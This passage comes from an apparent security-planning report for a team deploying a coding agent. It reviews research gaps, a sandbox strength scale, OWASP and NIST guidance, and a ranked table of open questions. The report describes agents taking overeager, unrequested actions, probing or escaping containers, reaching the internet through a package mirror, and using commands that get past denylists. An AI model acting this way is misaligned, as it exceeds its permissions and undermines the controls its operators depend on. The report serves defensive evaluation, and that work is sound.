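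**Isolation and access control.** Five of the papers propose ways to isolate agents and six propose ways to control their permissions, but none compares the two kinds of system on the same benchmark. The papers therefore don't show which stops more attacks, or whether using both stops more than either alone. Rashidi suggests using the planted weaknesses of SandboxEscapeBench or the risky operations of RedCode as a common test. RedCode seems the better choice, since SandboxEscapeBench counts only escapes from a container and would favour isolation. The test would need four conditions (no defence, each defence alone, and both) and a set of harmless tasks to measure how much each defence hinders ordinary work. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on the same tasks, but Caper combines an isolated copy with a model's judgement, so the comparison doesn't show how much each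 contributes.

None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against the commands that bypassed real denylists in Chen and Lin's study, although Rashidi points out that this would need no new infrastructure. The test would be most informative for systems that judge a command by its text. If a container has no write access to a file, every command that tries to change the file fails, so the test would only confirm that the container is configured correctly.

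**Stale checks and tool descriptions.** In Rashidi's sample, papers on outdated checks and papers on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) never cite each other, although both deal with approvals that stay in force after what was approved has changed. Rechecking just before use might help in both cases. Kraishan's study of MCP servers, which is not in Rashidi's survey, comes close to connecting the two topics but does not test rechecking.

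**Mistakes by policy authors.** Rashidi wants a study of the mistakes people make when they write access policies, and considers this gap more consequential than the three above. Ting Yan's experiment with standing rules, published a month after the survey, answers a small part of this question, but engineers who write policies for a coding agent may make different mistakes from lay people setting rules for a personal assistant.

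None of the access-control papers deals with overeager actions, which an agent is permitted to take but nobody requested. Outside the survey's sample, Anthropic and Ji and colleagues have both tested an approval classifier on such actions, which narrows the gap. Rashidi proposes replaying the recorded runs from Qu and colleagues' benchmark through a system such as PORTICO to see how many overeager actions it blocks. The result would depend heavily on who writes PORTICO's contracts. Somebody who knows that a scenario's trap is a backup file can easily write a contract that protects it, so the writers should see only the user's request. A replay also can't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

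None of these later or neighbouring studies closes a gap completely. The evidence for the gaps is also indirect, as Rashidi acknowledges, because it consists of missing citations and missing shared tests in papers found by a single search. To check whether a gap still exists, a team can look for newer papers that cite work on both sides of it.

### A common scale for sandboxes

Comparisons would be easier if everyone described sandboxes in the same terms. The scoring scheme that Coder's chief executive applied to OpenAI's test environment, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, is an attempt at this. Its seven layers are isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. The strength scores have these meanings:

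| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
| 1 | The agent's process can ignore the control |
| 2 | Software enforces the control, and an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and the process can't undo it |
| 4 | The thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the user can adjust the control. E2B, a cloud sandbox that uses Firecracker microVMs, gets a 4 for isolation but only a 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them freely. The taxonomy's author calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and readable credentials "a false sense of security".

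On this scale, the team's container would probably get a 3 for isolation, a 2 for its egress proxy and a 1 for its repository token. The token's score alone would fail the scheme's check for data theft, which requires at least a 2. The network score describes the container's own connections but doesn't seem to cover what a permitted service can reach, so the team could move its token, pass the check and still have a mirror with a route to the internet.

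The author recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This works only if everything the agent does passes through both products. In one of the author's examples, Claude Code combined with a sandbox called nono gets the same scores as nono alone. Readers can't tell from the scores whether a second safeguard would catch what the first one misses.

Coder's chief executive, writing for TechRadar, points out that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as automatic replacement of credentials, and that its logging score does not account for how quickly a person hears about a problem. The project includes a probe that users can run inside a real sandbox. Its scores would be better evidence than the current ones, which come mostly from documentation.

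### OWASP's and NIST's work

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for AI agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The entries include hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and people trusting an agent's explanations too readily. The list contains no measurements, but the team can use it to look for types of failure they forgot to test. Poisoned memory, for instance, would matter if the agent kept notes from one session to the next. Overeager actions have no entry of their own, so the team would have to list them under misuse of tools or rogue agents.

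OWASP is also developing AIVSS, a system for scoring the risks of AI agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. OWASP says the system will need updates, so any reported score should include the version number.

NIST has several relevant projects. Their recent titles use "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". One project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its five proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for one use case in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the only draft text on the project's page was an outline for predictive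 AI, so the team shouldn't postpone any decision until the version for agents appears.

Work on identity and authorisation has gone further. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access that somebody can revoke, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. An agent using a token from a developer's personal account would violate the first of these. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. The demonstrations could show whether short-lived agent credentials work with ordinary developer tools, which matters more to the team than the principles do.

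### Which evidence to expect

Incident reports may become easier to compare. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. A serious overeager deletion could count as a control incident, even if the agent had permission to delete. An action that results from a prompt injection would not, because the agencies treat it as instructed by the attacker. Counts of control incidents will therefore leave out prompt injection, one of the team's main threats, so the team needs a separate entry for it in its own log.

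NIST, the NSA and CISA's voluntary incident practices date from 16 October 2026. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they ask organisations to share incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and to share details with the public where appropriate. They set no publication schedule that the team could plan around. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The team could become a victim, so it should ask its suppliers how soon they would tell it about an incident that affects its code or credentials.

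Outside evaluators with access to a laboratory can read transcripts and test unreleased models, which published benchmarks don't allow. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is the nearest concrete source. It could help explain why the models kept acting against real systems, but it is unlikely to show how often this happens in ordinary coding. The list should record what the evaluators could see for each such report.

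**Legally required audits** could provide evidence that voluntary ones don't, since a company can't skip them when it expects a bad result. But the team may not see the findings, because a law can require an audit without requiring the company to publish it. The auditor may also check only whether the company followed its own procedures. When such a law covers one of its suppliers, the team should note the date of the first audit, what the auditor has to examine, and who receives the report.

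### Eight questions for the coding agent

The table ranks the team's questions by how far an answer would change what it does.

| Question | Best evidence and date | Observation that would change the answer | Where it would appear | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the agent reach the internet through the package mirror? | Assume yes: OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 | The mirror has no outbound connection, and requests for missing packages fail | A test from inside the container; the mirror's log | Whether to run the agent before replacing the mirror |
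| 2. How many dangerous actions does the classifier miss on the team's own requests? | 17% of 52 real actions (Anthropic, March 2026); 70.3% on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues, April 2026) | At most 12 misses in 100, or at least 28 | The team's own test | Whether to keep automatic approval |
| 3. How often does the agent propose a dangerous action that nobody requested? | No rate for ordinary work; the 2026 benchmarks disagree | About 15 cases in 3,000 sessions, or only one or two | Ten weeks of session logs | How much the agent may do without a person |
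| 4. Does the agent probe its container in ordinary work? | No rate; the known cases come from cybersecurity tests in 2026 | One deliberate attempt to read a host file or get past the proxy | Logs of the host and the proxy | Whether to pause the agent and add a microVM at once |
| 5. Does an approval still work after the approved thing has changed? | Assume yes: 51.1% of MCP servers with several versions had changed (Kraishan, 2026) | The agent program asks again after each change | The team's own test; details of the flaws from Pwn2Own | Whether to lock approved scripts and pin tool versions |
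| 6. Do the team's developers refuse dangerous requests when prompts are rare and clear? | 17% refused early in a session (Anthropic, August 2026); 59.6% blocked (Ting Yan, August 2026) | They refuse nearly all planted imitations | The team's own exercise | Which actions may depend on a person's approval |
| 7. Can an agent escape from a microVM? | Design and expert advice; no public benchmark as of October 2026 | A confirmed escape by an agent | AISI's publications; security notices for Firecracker | Whether to give the agent its own hardware |
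| 8. Do the deny rules cover every command with the same effect? | Assume no: 69.0–98.6% of lists were incomplete (Chen and Lin, 2026) | A thorough search finds no alternative | A test in a copy of the container | Hardly any, since other controls must hold anyway |

The questions aren't ranked by how much researchers know about them. There is less evidence about microVMs than about almost anything else in the table, but that question ranks seventh because a microVM would protect the server better than the current container, even if an agent occasionally escaped from the microVM. The survey's gap between isolation and access control isn't listed because the team would want both, whichever turned out to be stronger.

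The team can answer the question about the mirror in an afternoon, but the one about overeager actions requires ten weeks of logs that somebody has to read, so the team should start collecting them now. The log of approvals should include actions that the classifier allowed, because a record of blocked actions alone would miss the most important cases, the overeager actions that the classifier failed to block.

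The team can review the list whenever it repeats the escape test, and sooner if the classifier or the mirror changes. If several reviews pass with no new evidence on an entry, the team should either pay for its own test or record that it accepts the uncertainty and name the person who accepted it.
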